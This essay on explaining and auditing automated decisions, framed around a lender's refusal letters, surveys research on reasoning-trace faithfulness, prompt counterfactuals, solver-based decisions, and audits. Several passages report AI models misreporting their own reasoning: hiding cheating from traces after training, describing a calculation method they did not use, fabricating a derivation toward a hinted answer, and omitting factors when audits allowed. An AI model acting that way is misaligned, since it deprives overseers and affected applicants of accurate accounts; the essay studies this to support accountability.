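Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the cue test confuses an unfaithful trace with an incomplete one. Any short account of a language model's computation has to leave things out. They replaced each trace that had failed the cue test with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace must have been contributing to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the traces in many of their settings, and for 60% in one.

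They also generated up to 128 traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of a given number would mention the cue. For one small model and the professor cue, this reached almost 90% with sixteen traces. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the chance can be that high even when most traces omit the cue. If each trace has a 25% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of eight does is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. With two less conspicuous cues, extra traces made little difference.

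A trace that omits some influences can still report real ones, as Zaman and Srivastava argue, but for accountability the omission can itself be the problem. An applicant gets only one letter, and if it leaves out "a colleague thinks we should refuse", the applicant isn't told about the influence they would want to contest.

Reasoning traces seem to be more dependable when a model needs them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links their effect on the answer to the difficulty of the task. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports similar findings and adds that large models without special training in reasoning tend to bypass their own traces. Research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that, on easier questions, a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. Refusing someone because of one missed payment takes little reasoning,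 so traces are probably least dependable for routine refusals.

Traces can still reveal misconduct, and Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which they exposed models that were cheating on their tasks. When the experimenters then trained a model to keep signs of cheating out of its traces, it learned to write harmless-looking traces and kept cheating. A lender that wants to learn from its model's traces should therefore not train the model to make them look good. Even training meant to make traces more faithful has to target a particular measure of faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the gains may not carry over to other measures.

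A model's reasoning trace is better used to find possible problems with a decision than to rule them out. A lender has good reason to investigate if the trace mentions that a loan applicant's surname sounds foreign, but learns very little about whether the surname mattered if the trace leaves this out.

### Do a model's own reasons help to predict it?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether reading a model's explanation helps anyone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or a worker was about to resign. Other models then had to predict the answer for a similar person, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

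gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 30%. Gains for the 18 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, ranged from 11% to 37%. Their explanations therefore contained information about how they decide, though most of the wrong predictions stayed wrong.

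Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor given one got the next case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, which would kill four men, rather than swerve, which would kill four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which would kill the four men.

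An applicant who read only the first explanation would have found it principled. Running the model on the swapped case immediately exposed the problem, and a lender can run the same test on its own files.

### Changing the text and running the model again

A counterfactual explanation of a language model's decision must account for inputs that are sentences rather than numbers, and for outputs that vary from run to run. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) proposed a method for this in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*. They illustrate the problem with the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Over 100 runs, an older model, GPT-2, wrote mostly gloomy stories but some cheerful ones. Rerunning the same prompt might therefore turn a gloomy story into a cheerful one, so a single such change can't be attributed to removing "horrible". Removing the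 word does, however, change the average tone of the stories over many runs.

The method runs each prompt several times and uses a second program to classify the outputs. If the share of outputs with some property, such as "recommends refusal", is above a chosen threshold, the software replaces one word or sentence at a time with underscores and repeats the runs. Any piece whose replacement brings the share below the threshold is an explanation. The software then tries combinations of the remaining pieces, smallest first, and discards any that contain an explanation already found.

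Suppose the lender's language model refuses an applicant in nine runs out of ten, and the lender sets the threshold at five refusals. Hiding the sentence about the missed payment reduces the refusals to four, and hiding "I have been caring for my mother since the spring" reduces them to two. Both sentences count as explanations because hiding either one brings the refusals below the threshold. The lender may be dismayed by the second, since caregiving is not in its policy and may not have appeared in the trace either. The applicant might also want to know that the model approved the unchanged application in one run out of ten.

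Goethals and colleagues tried the method on models that turned headlines into news stories. For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", the model OLMo wrote stories that the classifier labelled right-leaning in eight runs out of ten. Hiding "Trump" reduced this to none, and hiding "to" reduced it to one. The second result is useful even though "to" hardly seems a reason for anything, because it suggests that the model's slant depends on trivial details of wording.

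The influential words also affected OLMo's stories when they appeared in other headlines. For 100 new headlines containing many of the twenty most influential words, 49.8% of the stories leaned right, compared with 38.3% for randomly chosen headlines. Replacing those words with synonyms reduced the share to 31.4%.

Ten runs are too few to explain an individual decision. If a model's true refusal rate is 60%, hiding a sentence that makes no difference will produce fewer than five refusals in ten runs about one time in six. A file of thirty such sentences would yield about five false explanations. Goethals and colleagues used 100 runs when they looked for rare toxic outputs, and a lender should use as many before it puts a sentence from the file in a letter.

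Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used a more targeted method than hiding each sentence in turn. They had an AI agent form hypotheses about a model's odd behaviour and test each by editing the prompt. In one case, a model had turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The agent traced this to the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the agent changed this to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. An investigation typically takes 5 to 15 such experiments and costs one or two dollars, which a lender could afford for every refusal that someone disputes.

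### What a model's internal activity reveals

Another approach is to examine the activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Researchers at Anthropic have used them to directly detect false accounts that a model gives of its own reasoning. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in schools. In another case, described by Barez and colleagues, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find a step that would fit.

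This is stronger evidence than a cue test because it shows how the hint produced the answer. But such analyses require substantial resources, are hard to apply to the largest models, and are sometimes difficult even for experts to interpret.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read activations using less compute help to explain particular outputs. An AI agent saw a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and had to estimate whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. It could also use one of three tools: one that answers questions about the activations, one that describes them in words, or one that breaks them down into labelled features. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions for either model studied, and the result was the same when other companies' models made the predictions.

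The tools often detected both the relevant phrase and the resulting behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The tool that describes activations in words produced an explicit statement that the phrase caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. A lender using it might learn that the model had represented both the applicant's mother and a refusal, but not whether one led to the other.

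The same kinds of tools have helped researchers find habits that someone deliberately trained into a model. These habits tend to show up as concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of an ordinary decision is usually in the file. Karvonen and colleagues also note that they tested only tools that read activations, on behaviour that text edits could explain. Tools that trace the model's internal connections might do better. For now, a lender that wants to know why its model refused one person will learn more from editing the file than from reading the model's activations.

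### Letting written rules make the decision

A lender can avoid much of this difficulty by not letting the language model make the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, introduces VERDICT, a system that takes this approach to determining whether a patient meets the entry criteria for a clinical trial. Language models translate the criteria and the patient's record into a formal list of conditions and values. A solver, a program that uses logic to check whether a set of conditions can all be true together, then makes the decision.

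Suppose the lender adopted this design with a new policy. Applicants need an income of at least 35,000, at least six months in their current job, and no missed payment in the past two years unless the bank caused it. For the refused applicant, the language model might produce:

| Fact | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 40,000, from the application form | Observed |
| Missed payment | One, in March 2025, from the credit report | Observed |
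| Did the bank cause it? | No, which the policy assumes without evidence | Filled in by policy |
| Time in current job | Not in the file | Unresolved |

The solver finds that these values cannot satisfy the policy, so the lender refuses the loan. Besides the decision, the system returns a trace, assumptions and pivotal conditions. The trace is the logical derivation, here from the missed payment and the assumption about the bank to the refusal. The assumptions are the unresolved values that a favourable decision would depend on, here at least six months in the job. The pivotal conditions are the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision. A language model turns all this into readable prose only after the solver has finished.

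Either removing the missed payment or adding proof that the bank caused it would be enough to reverse this refusal. The published method looks for only one smallest set of changes, so it might return only the first. An applicant whose bank had a computer failure on the day of the missed payment needs to know about the second. A lender should therefore have the solver list every set of that size that would reverse the decision.

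The formal step did not make decisions less accurate. Accuracy was measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted patients who are truly eligible with the share of eligible patients who are accepted. A perfect score is 1. On 552 patient-trial pairs, VERDICT scored 0.900 using GPT-4.1, compared with 0.884 for the best system in which the same model decided alone. On 363 pairs from another collection, using GPT-5-mini, the scores were 0.828 and 0.776. This lead may not hold with the much stronger language models now available.

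The difference in consistency was larger. When language models made the decision themselves, they followed the policy on missing information in only 71% to 81% of cases, even after the researchers had applied the policy to each condition.

The researchers also edited patients' records so that a system's stated reasons for rejecting the patients no longer applied, then ran the system again. The language-model systems reversed their decision in only 27% to 65% of cases. A clinician judged about 80% of a sample of the edits valid, so bad edits may explain some of the failures. Even so, the failure to reverse is a serious defect for anyone who relies on the stated reasons. A loan applicant, for example, could fix every problem listed in a refusal letter and be refused again. In VERDICT, the reversal follows logically, provided that the solver receives the new facts correctly.

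In a blind comparison, a clinician preferred VERDICT's explanations to one rival system's in 13 of 16 cases, with three ties, and to another's in 11 of 16, with two ties. This is limited evidence, since it comes from one clinician making 32 comparisons on synthetic patient records.

VERDICT can still be wrong about the facts. The researchers traced the causes of all 59 of its disagreements with the official answers for the second collection. In 31, it had filled in missing information differently from the people who wrote the answers, and in 10 it had misread the text. If the language model misreads a bank's letter, the solver will derive a logically valid refusal from a false value. But the table shows that value next to its source, where the applicant or a reviewer can find it. A colleague's remark that "we should refuse this one" could affect the outcome only by changing an entry in the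 same table.

The design suits decisions with criteria that can be written down, such as eligibility for a loan or a benefit. An employer ranking job applicants could add "leadership potential" as a condition, but a language model would have to supply the value, and nobody would know why it produced "low" for a particular applicant.

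## Checking that an explanation is true

According to the lender's letter, a single missed payment decided the case. The applicant who scored 440 cannot run the model to check this, so they have to trust the lender. But the lender has an interest in which reasons it gives.

### When the two sides want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative uses of explanations from adversarial ones. When engineers look for faults in a model, everyone involved wants the most revealing explanation. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it benefits from one that is hard to contest. People who deal with each other regularly have a reason to be honest, because they would lose trust later if they gave a false explanation, but an applicant may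 ask a bank for only one loan. CK could see that something was wrong only because the information from Dun & Bradstreet contradicted itself.

Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can pick from many defensible explanations without lying, because a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently depending on the model. Researchers have also shown repeatedly that an organisation can make an explanation hide a factor that its model uses.

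Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are not useful even when an outside auditor can run the model, because the auditor can then look for discrimination directly and would do better to ignore the bank's explanations. They conclude that after-the-fact explanations help engineers but are trivial or harmful in a dispute. A society that does not want to give the bank this much discretion would have to insist on readable models, although Bordt and colleagues knew of no research on how well those work when interests conflict.

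### Holding the lender to one method

One reply is to take some of these choices away from the lender. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, designed a system that does this with cryptography:

1. Before any applications arrive, the lender publishes a commitment to its model. This is a string of characters that reveals nothing about the model but cannot match a different one. The lender also fixes the settings of the explanation method, a version of LIME.
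2. The applicant sends their data and a random number. The software combines this number with one that the lender has already committed to, and uses the result to generate LIME's variations of the file, so the lender cannot pick convenient ones.
3. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it calculated the explanation correctly with the committed model but does not disclose the model.
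4. The applicant's software checks the proof.

With neural networks and standard LIME, producing a proof took at most a minute and a half, and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

This stops the lender from deciding with one model and explaining another. But the proof shows only that the calculation was done correctly. LIME's weights can change with how widely the variations are spread, and the lender could prove that it had calculated the weights correctly whichever spread it chose. A regulator could solve that problem by choosing the settings itself. This kind of proof also can't establish that the missed payment really happened.

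### Why an auditor should not ignore the letter

Bordt and colleagues rightly argue that an auditor looking for discrimination should not rely on the bank's explanations, but the auditor should still check them, because ignoring them leaves the applicant's letter unchecked. Even if a model has no unique true reason for a decision, many statements about it are false. "With no missed payments, you would have scored 500" is true or false regardless of the method that produced it, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model once.

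In American lending, giving a false reason is itself a breach. So is leaving out any principal reason, according to the official commentary on Regulation B, quoted in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). Otherwise, a creditor could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and give only a harmless reason.

After-the-fact explanations can therefore still be useful in a dispute, as long as they contain testable statements and someone independent tests them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) distinguishes internal auditors, who work within the organisation; external auditors, whom it hires; and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. An internal auditor can usually get any file but has the same employer as the person who wrote the letter. A journalist is independent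 but may see only the letters that applicants hand over. The checks below need different amounts of access, so some auditors cannot carry out all of them.

### Reproducing the decision

The auditor first recalculates the score, which requires the decision record and a way to run the version of the model named in it. If the lender published a cryptographic commitment to each version when it came into use, as in *ExpProof*, the auditor can also check that the lender has not substituted a different version.

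If an auditor reruns an ordinary scoring model and gets a different score from the stored one, the lender has used a different version, changed an input or overridden the model. With a language model, the auditor would have to run the same file many times to see whether the recorded decision is typical.

A perfect match does not show that the inputs were true. If they include a missed payment that never happened, the model will return 440 every time, so the auditor also has to compare the inputs with the original documents. In the records that Tsakalakis and colleagues describe, each fact can be traced to whoever supplied it, so the auditor knows whom to ask. A match also does not show that the stated reasons are correct. A model that nobody can interpret would still return 440 if the letter wrongly gave the applicant's income as the reason.

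### Changing the stated factor

To test the reasons, the auditor changes the factor named in the letter, keeps everything else the same and runs the model again. If the letter says that a clean payment record would have been enough, the new score must be at least 500. The auditor needs to be able to run the model on invented files, but does not need to see inside it. If the lender issues explanation cards like those of Günther and colleagues, the auditor can also test files at the edge of the range where the advice is supposed to hold. On its card, the lender promised approval with a balance of 12,000 and an income of at least 35,000, and a file with exactly those values scores 500, which is just enough for approval.

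Attributions are harder to test like this because they do not specify what the factor should change to. Suppose the auditor wants to test the effect of removing the applicant's balance of 4,000. Replacing the balance with zero lowers the score by 40 points, but replacing it with the approved customer's 8,000 raises the score by 40. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement value can strongly affect which explanation method performs best in such tests.

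Researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one test that removes the highest-ranked factors and measures how far the prediction falls, and another that keeps only those factors. A further test checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the prediction for the reference case. Methods such as SHAP pass this test automatically because their attributions are designed to add up this way. A lender that reports a high "faithfulness score" should therefore specify which test it used.

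Changing one factor at a time can miss real reasons for a decision. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with two missed payments and anyone with an income under 20,000. If both apply to someone, changing either one alone still leaves them refused, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The auditor would have to change both together to see the decision change.

An auditor with limited time who tests mainly the factors that the lender names can also miss factors that the letter leaves out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this way of testing rewards omission. In the paper's set-up, a language model reports, for each factor, the chance that changing it would change the answer, as a number between 0 and 1. The auditor estimates the true number from a few reruns, three by default, and imposes a penalty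 equal to the square of the difference between the reported number and the estimate.

Suppose the true number for a factor is 0.5. Even an honest report of 0.5 receives an average penalty of 0.25 ÷ 3, or about 0.08, because three reruns can only give 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. If the auditor tests only factors that the model reports as important, reporting 0 carries no penalty. If the auditor tests the factor regardless, reporting 0 carries an average penalty of 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33, so an honest report is the better choice. When Zhang and colleagues told five commercial language models the payoffs, the models almost always switched between omitting the factor and reporting it honestly as the audit rule changed.

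The people who write a lender's letters could have a similar incentive. Zhang and colleagues recommend setting aside part of the testing budget for factors whether or not the report mentions them. An auditor of the lender should therefore sometimes change the applicant's address or age, even if no letter has mentioned either.

### Comparing nearly identical people

The auditor can look for real applicants who match on the stated reasons instead of inventing files. If the rejection letter cites income, balance and one missed payment, but the lender approved someone with the same three values, something else must have affected the decision. This check requires the facts and decisions for many applicants, but no access to the model. Because it uses real decisions, it can also expose an employee who makes exceptions for friends, which rerunning the model cannot do.

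FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) used this check and the previous one to compare explanation tools on American credit data. Each tool had to name four factors behind the refusal of each of 3,000 applicants. The researchers then found the person who most resembled the applicant on those four factors and checked whether the model would accept them. In a separate test, they improved the four factors and ran the model again. The average results for complex models, which used hundreds of factors, were:

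| Source of the four factors | Look-alikes accepted | Applicants accepted after the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, choosing what counted most against the applicant | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% |

SHAP did far better than chance, and LIME did only slightly better. Two other tools also used SHAP but ranked factors by the size of their effect, regardless of whether they had helped or harmed the applicant. The model accepted 15% to 24% of these tools' look-alikes. Under the invented lender's formula, an applicant with an income of 70, a balance of 4 and three missed payments scores 440. Compared with the approved customer, their attributions are +80 for income, −40 for balance and −180 for missed payments. Ranking by size would list their high income as the second reason for refusal, even though it raised their score.

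The 13% is low partly because four factors out of hundreds cannot change a prediction much. Changing one factor also leaves related factors as they were, whereas look-alikes tend to match on those too, so a wrong reason can pass the look-alike test more easily. If a model penalises people for living in a particular district, and most people with low balances live there, a letter that gives the balance as the reason could still pass.

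The other difficulty is finding enough similar people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied an outsider, such as a consumer group, who collects decisions and explanations but cannot run the model. They considered explanations that hold within a region around a person, which includes those from LIME but not SHAP. To estimate how often such explanations are wrong, the outsider needs several people in the same region, so the number of cases required grows as the regions shrink. If each region contains one applicant in 100,000, a collection of 10,000 cases will average only 0.1 cases per region.

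The region an explanation covers can be far smaller than that. In an artificial example with d factors, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that a linear explanation either fails for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most one case in 3ᵈ⁻¹. With twenty factors, that is one in 1.2 billion. They conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations of complex models are trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. The problem is much smaller with few factors, and even with many, a single approved look-alike can disprove a letter that claims to state a general rule.

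### Comparing methods

An auditor who can run the model can also explain the same refusal with a second method. If SHAP attributes the refusal to the missed payment and the other method attributes it to income, the reason given in the letter may depend on which method the lender chose. Krishna and colleagues found that explanations often vary in this way. The auditor should check whether the two methods measure different things before accusing anyone of an error, and should also ask the lender for proof that it chose its method before seeing the results.

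Explanation methods can agree because they make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. In FinRegLab's comparison, the inaccurate tools mostly agreed with one another, as the accurate ones did. Comparing methods is useful for finding refusals where they conflict, which reviewers can then test by changing the factors.

### Trying the method where the answer is known

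The auditor can also test the lender's explanation software on a model built to rely on known factors, whereas the checks so far use a model whose true reasons nobody knows. For example, the auditor could create artificial applicants, give each one an address, and score them with the invented lender's original formula, which ignores addresses. If the software lists the address as a main reason for a refusal, it is wrong. This test requires the lender's explanation software and its settings, but not the lender's model or any real person's data.

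In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced a simple version of this test for methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier's decision. They replaced what the classifier had learned with random numbers, which should have changed the explanations. Some popular methods still highlighted much the same outlines, so they were largely tracing the edges in the picture instead of explaining the model.

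Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on real breast cancer diagnoses, reaching 96% accuracy, and another on random diagnoses. The SHAP explanations for the two were hard to tell apart. SHAP may have described both models correctly, since the second also used factors in the data, even though they had no real connection to the random diagnoses. But a reader could not have told from the explanations which model had learned anything about cancer.

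In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues planted false clues in training images to produce models that verifiably relied on them. The explanation methods were ineffective at revealing a clue to someone who did not already know what to look for, especially an inconspicuous one such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a false clue that the model did not use. An unremarkable explanation is therefore poor evidence for an auditor that a model does not rely on false clues. The cue tests on language models also plant a known influence.

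When researchers cannot plant a known answer, they can measure each factor's effect by changing that factor. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP this way on 116 features of a model's internal activity. The correlation between SHAP's importance for a feature and the measured effect of changing it was only 0.26 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. SHAP did not reliably indicate the effect's direction. In the part of the study that used a linear model, that model's weights indicated direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. These features are very different from incomes and missed payments, so the figures do not carry over to lending, where SHAP did well in FinRegLab's tests.

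A method can also work on the artificial model but fail on the real one. The auditor can reduce this risk by making the artificial model as complicated as the lender's, for example by retraining the same type of model, with the same number of factors, on outcomes that follow a known rule.

### An audit of 200 refusals

Suppose the lender has replaced its formula with a model that nobody can read, and refused 10,000 people last year. An outside auditor picks 200 of these refusals at random and recalculates the main reason for each. The auditor uses independent software but keeps the reference case that the lender had fixed in writing. The stated reason matches the recalculated one in 170 cases, or 85%.

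Another sample would have given a slightly different figure. The usual formula for a 95% interval is:

0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200) = 0.85 ± 0.05

The rate for all refusals is therefore probably between 80% and 90%. About 1,500 of the 10,000 people received the wrong main reason, though the number could be anywhere from 1,000 to 2,000.

A rate of 85% may mean little. If missed payments are the main reason for 80% of refusals, a lender that printed "missed payments" in every letter would be right 80% of the time without explaining anything. The auditor should always calculate this baseline and compare the lender's rate with it. A match also shows only that the lender applied its method correctly. If the reference case is badly chosen, all 200 letters could match and still mislead, so the auditor should also change the stated factor in each file and check how this affects the decision.

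### What rate to accept

American examiners have insisted on checks like these without setting a pass mark. *Supervisory Highlights* (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau [CFPB], 2025) reported that car lenders, some of whose models used more than a thousand variables, had not validated that their method of selecting reasons gave accurate results. Examiners told them to test it. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) had already warned in a footnote that creditors must be able to validate after-the-fact explanations, and that this might not be possible for less interpretable models. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025.

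A regulator should look at why the letters were wrong before it settles on a number. The 30 mismatches might break down like this:

| Cause | Letters |
|---|---|
| Two reasons were almost tied, and the lender named the other one | 12 |
| The lender explained an old version of the model | 11 |
| The stated factor had almost no effect | 7 |

The twelve near-ties are the least serious, and the lender can prevent them by naming both reasons. The other 18 letters, 9% of the sample, are plainly wrong. The eleven with the old version probably share one cause, so every letter from the same period is suspect. The seven that named an irrelevant factor are the most worrying because they could hide the real reason.

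For a readable formula, the regulator should require a 100% match, since only a fault can produce a mismatch. For an opaque model, it could disregard near-ties if the letter names both reasons, and otherwise allow an error rate of perhaps 1%, provided the lender corrects every error it finds. The 1% limit is a judgement, but 9% is clearly too high, because a lender that gives one refused applicant in eleven a false reason cannot explain its model well enough to use it.

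A sample of 200 letters is too small to enforce a 1% limit on errors. Even if all 200 matched, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%. The auditor would need around 300 letters without an error to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%.

### The other thirty people

Even when the pass rate is high, the lender owes each of the 30 applicants with a wrong letter a corrected explanation and a new deadline for requesting a review, including the twelve whose reasons were almost tied. The refusal may have been right, but an applicant who was wrongly told that their balance was the cause had no reason to check their payment record, and may have missed the chance to report a false entry. Someone who has since saved 6,000 because of the letter has a strong claim that the lender should honour the advice in it.

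About 1,470 of the 9,800 letters that the auditor did not draw are probably wrong too. The lender can find them by recalculating the reasons for everyone. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* divides the factors into six groups, so each comparison with a reference case takes 64 runs of the model. With one comparison each, 10,000 refusals would take 640,000 runs, or less than seven minutes at the speed that Ribeiro and colleagues reported for a laptop in 2016.

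## Testing whether people can use an explanation

An accurate letter may still not help the applicant, who might misunderstand it or spend months saving when they should have reported a false entry. Researchers test explanations on people to find such problems.

Experiments on explanations measure whether people like an explanation, trust the decision more after reading it, understand how the decision was made, or act on it correctly, for example by appealing only if it was wrong. Studies often treat one of these as evidence of another. Accountability depends on understanding and correct action, because the people who hold a decision-maker to account can't judge a decision they don't understand, and a wrong refusal will usually stand unless the applicant challenges it. People can like a false explanation or trust a wrong decision, so neither liking nor trust shows that an explanation supports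 accountability.

### When fewer people appeal

In November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reported a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, who asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants learned how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, the intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of the process and 4.33 with an explanation of the outcome. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22. Feeling respected by the court seems to have been the main reason, accounting for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

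Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* similarly found that people thought AI court decisions fairer when those decisions were easier to interpret. Courts may welcome such results, but the Dublin figures don't show whether the people who lost interest in appealing had good grounds to appeal.

An explanation can quite properly put someone off. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," said a participant in the workshops described in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), while another pointed out that it might also show there was no reason to appeal. To tell good discouragement from bad, one has to know which decisions were wrong. Suppose the invented lender refuses 100 people, 20 of them wrongly, and its reviewers correct every wrong refusal that someone appeals:

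| Explanation | Appeals against the 20 wrong refusals | Appeals against the 80 right refusals | All appeals | Wrong refusals that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Useful | 16 | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| Merely reassuring | 5 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

Either explanation reduces appeals. A manager who counted only appeals would choose the reassuring one, even though it leaves more wrong refusals uncorrected than sending no explanation.

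The lender can find out which kind of explanation it has been sending by rechecking a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. About 5% of these refusals would be wrong with the useful explanation (4 of 76), compared with about 18% with the reassuring one (15 of 85).

### Explanations with nothing in them

Psychologists call an explanation "placebic" if it sounds like a reason but adds no information. An example would be a letter saying only that the lender assesses income, savings and payment history.

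*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether people notice when an explanation is empty. The study asked 189 Americans, in three equal groups, to choose when imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension, to receive the most money over their lives. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group also got useful explanations, for example that people with long lives should claim later because their monthly payments will be higher. Another got empty ones, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money. The third got none. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

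In the test, people who had received useful explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for those given empty ones and 2.87 for those given none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant, but the one between useful explanations and none was not, although people with useful explanations did earn significantly larger bonuses for accuracy. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

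How much people liked the agent was almost unrelated to how well they did (the correlation with their error was −0.07). Their answers about whether the practice had prepared them for the test were somewhat more informative (−0.39). Even so, a lender should ask people to use an explanation before asking what they think of it. Shymanski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test, and another in which empty explanations raised trust in a healthy-food recommender as much as real ones did.

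Ratings also depend on who gives them and whether they see more than one style of explanation. In a small pilot, *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) found that people who knew less about AI considered explained decisions less fair and less trustworthy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.52. Two lenders could therefore send identical letters and get different ratings because one's customers know less about AI. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) found that the style of an explanation affected how just a decision seemed mainly when people saw several styles, but a refused applicant sees only one.

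Ratings can still help people write better explanations. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), about 200 people rated counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different decision. Their satisfaction depended most on whether the change seemed feasible and whether they trusted the explanation. A lender could use such ratings to remove suggestions that applicants find unrealistic, but the ratings would not show whether applicants had misunderstood the remaining ones.

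### Factor lists or counterfactuals?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people understand a counterfactual better than a list of factors. Miller's finding that people want contrastive explanations suggests that they should. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people judging loan applications understood counterfactuals less well than explanations based on factors. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which counterfactuals led to better understanding, trust and satisfaction than LIME or another factor method among 118 participants who were not medical experts.

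In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices under four conditions. Some saw only an AI system's prediction. Others also saw scores for the importance of each factor, a counterfactual with exact values, or a counterfactual with a range for each factor. In the lender's case, an exact value would be "a balance of 10,000" and a range would be "a balance of 10,000 or more".

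Only the people who saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than those who saw no explanation. They also chose more often to let the system decide for them, provided they could see all the facts about the house. Röber and colleagues' conclusion that ranges are superior goes further than their results, because they found no significant difference between the three types of explanation. There is still a good practical case for ranges, because an applicant can see from them, as from Günther and colleagues' explanation cards, whether 11,000 would also do.

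Participants also had to predict the system's output for new houses. None of the three explanations significantly improved their predictions. People can evidently use an explanation to interpret one case without learning how the model behaves in others, so a lender that wants its explanations to help applicants plan ahead has to test for that separately. Developers seldom test explanations on users. Röber and colleagues cite a finding that only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method included a user test.

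### Which mistakes applicants notice

The largest of these experiments is also the closest to the lender's case. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five imaginary credit applications. Each participant saw the applicant's details, the decision and one type of explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. They earned money for every correct answer.

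Two of the decisions were correct. One refusal relied on false data, namely a debt collection account that the applicant's profile showed did not exist. Another relied entirely on the applicant's debt collection record and disregarded an income of £180,000. The last ignored an income of £280,000 and other relevant facts. Results for three of the four explanations were:

| Decision | List of all available data | Data and importance of the factors used | The same, plus the decision rule |
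|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Refusal based on false data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Refusal based on one factor alone | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | 36% | 31% |

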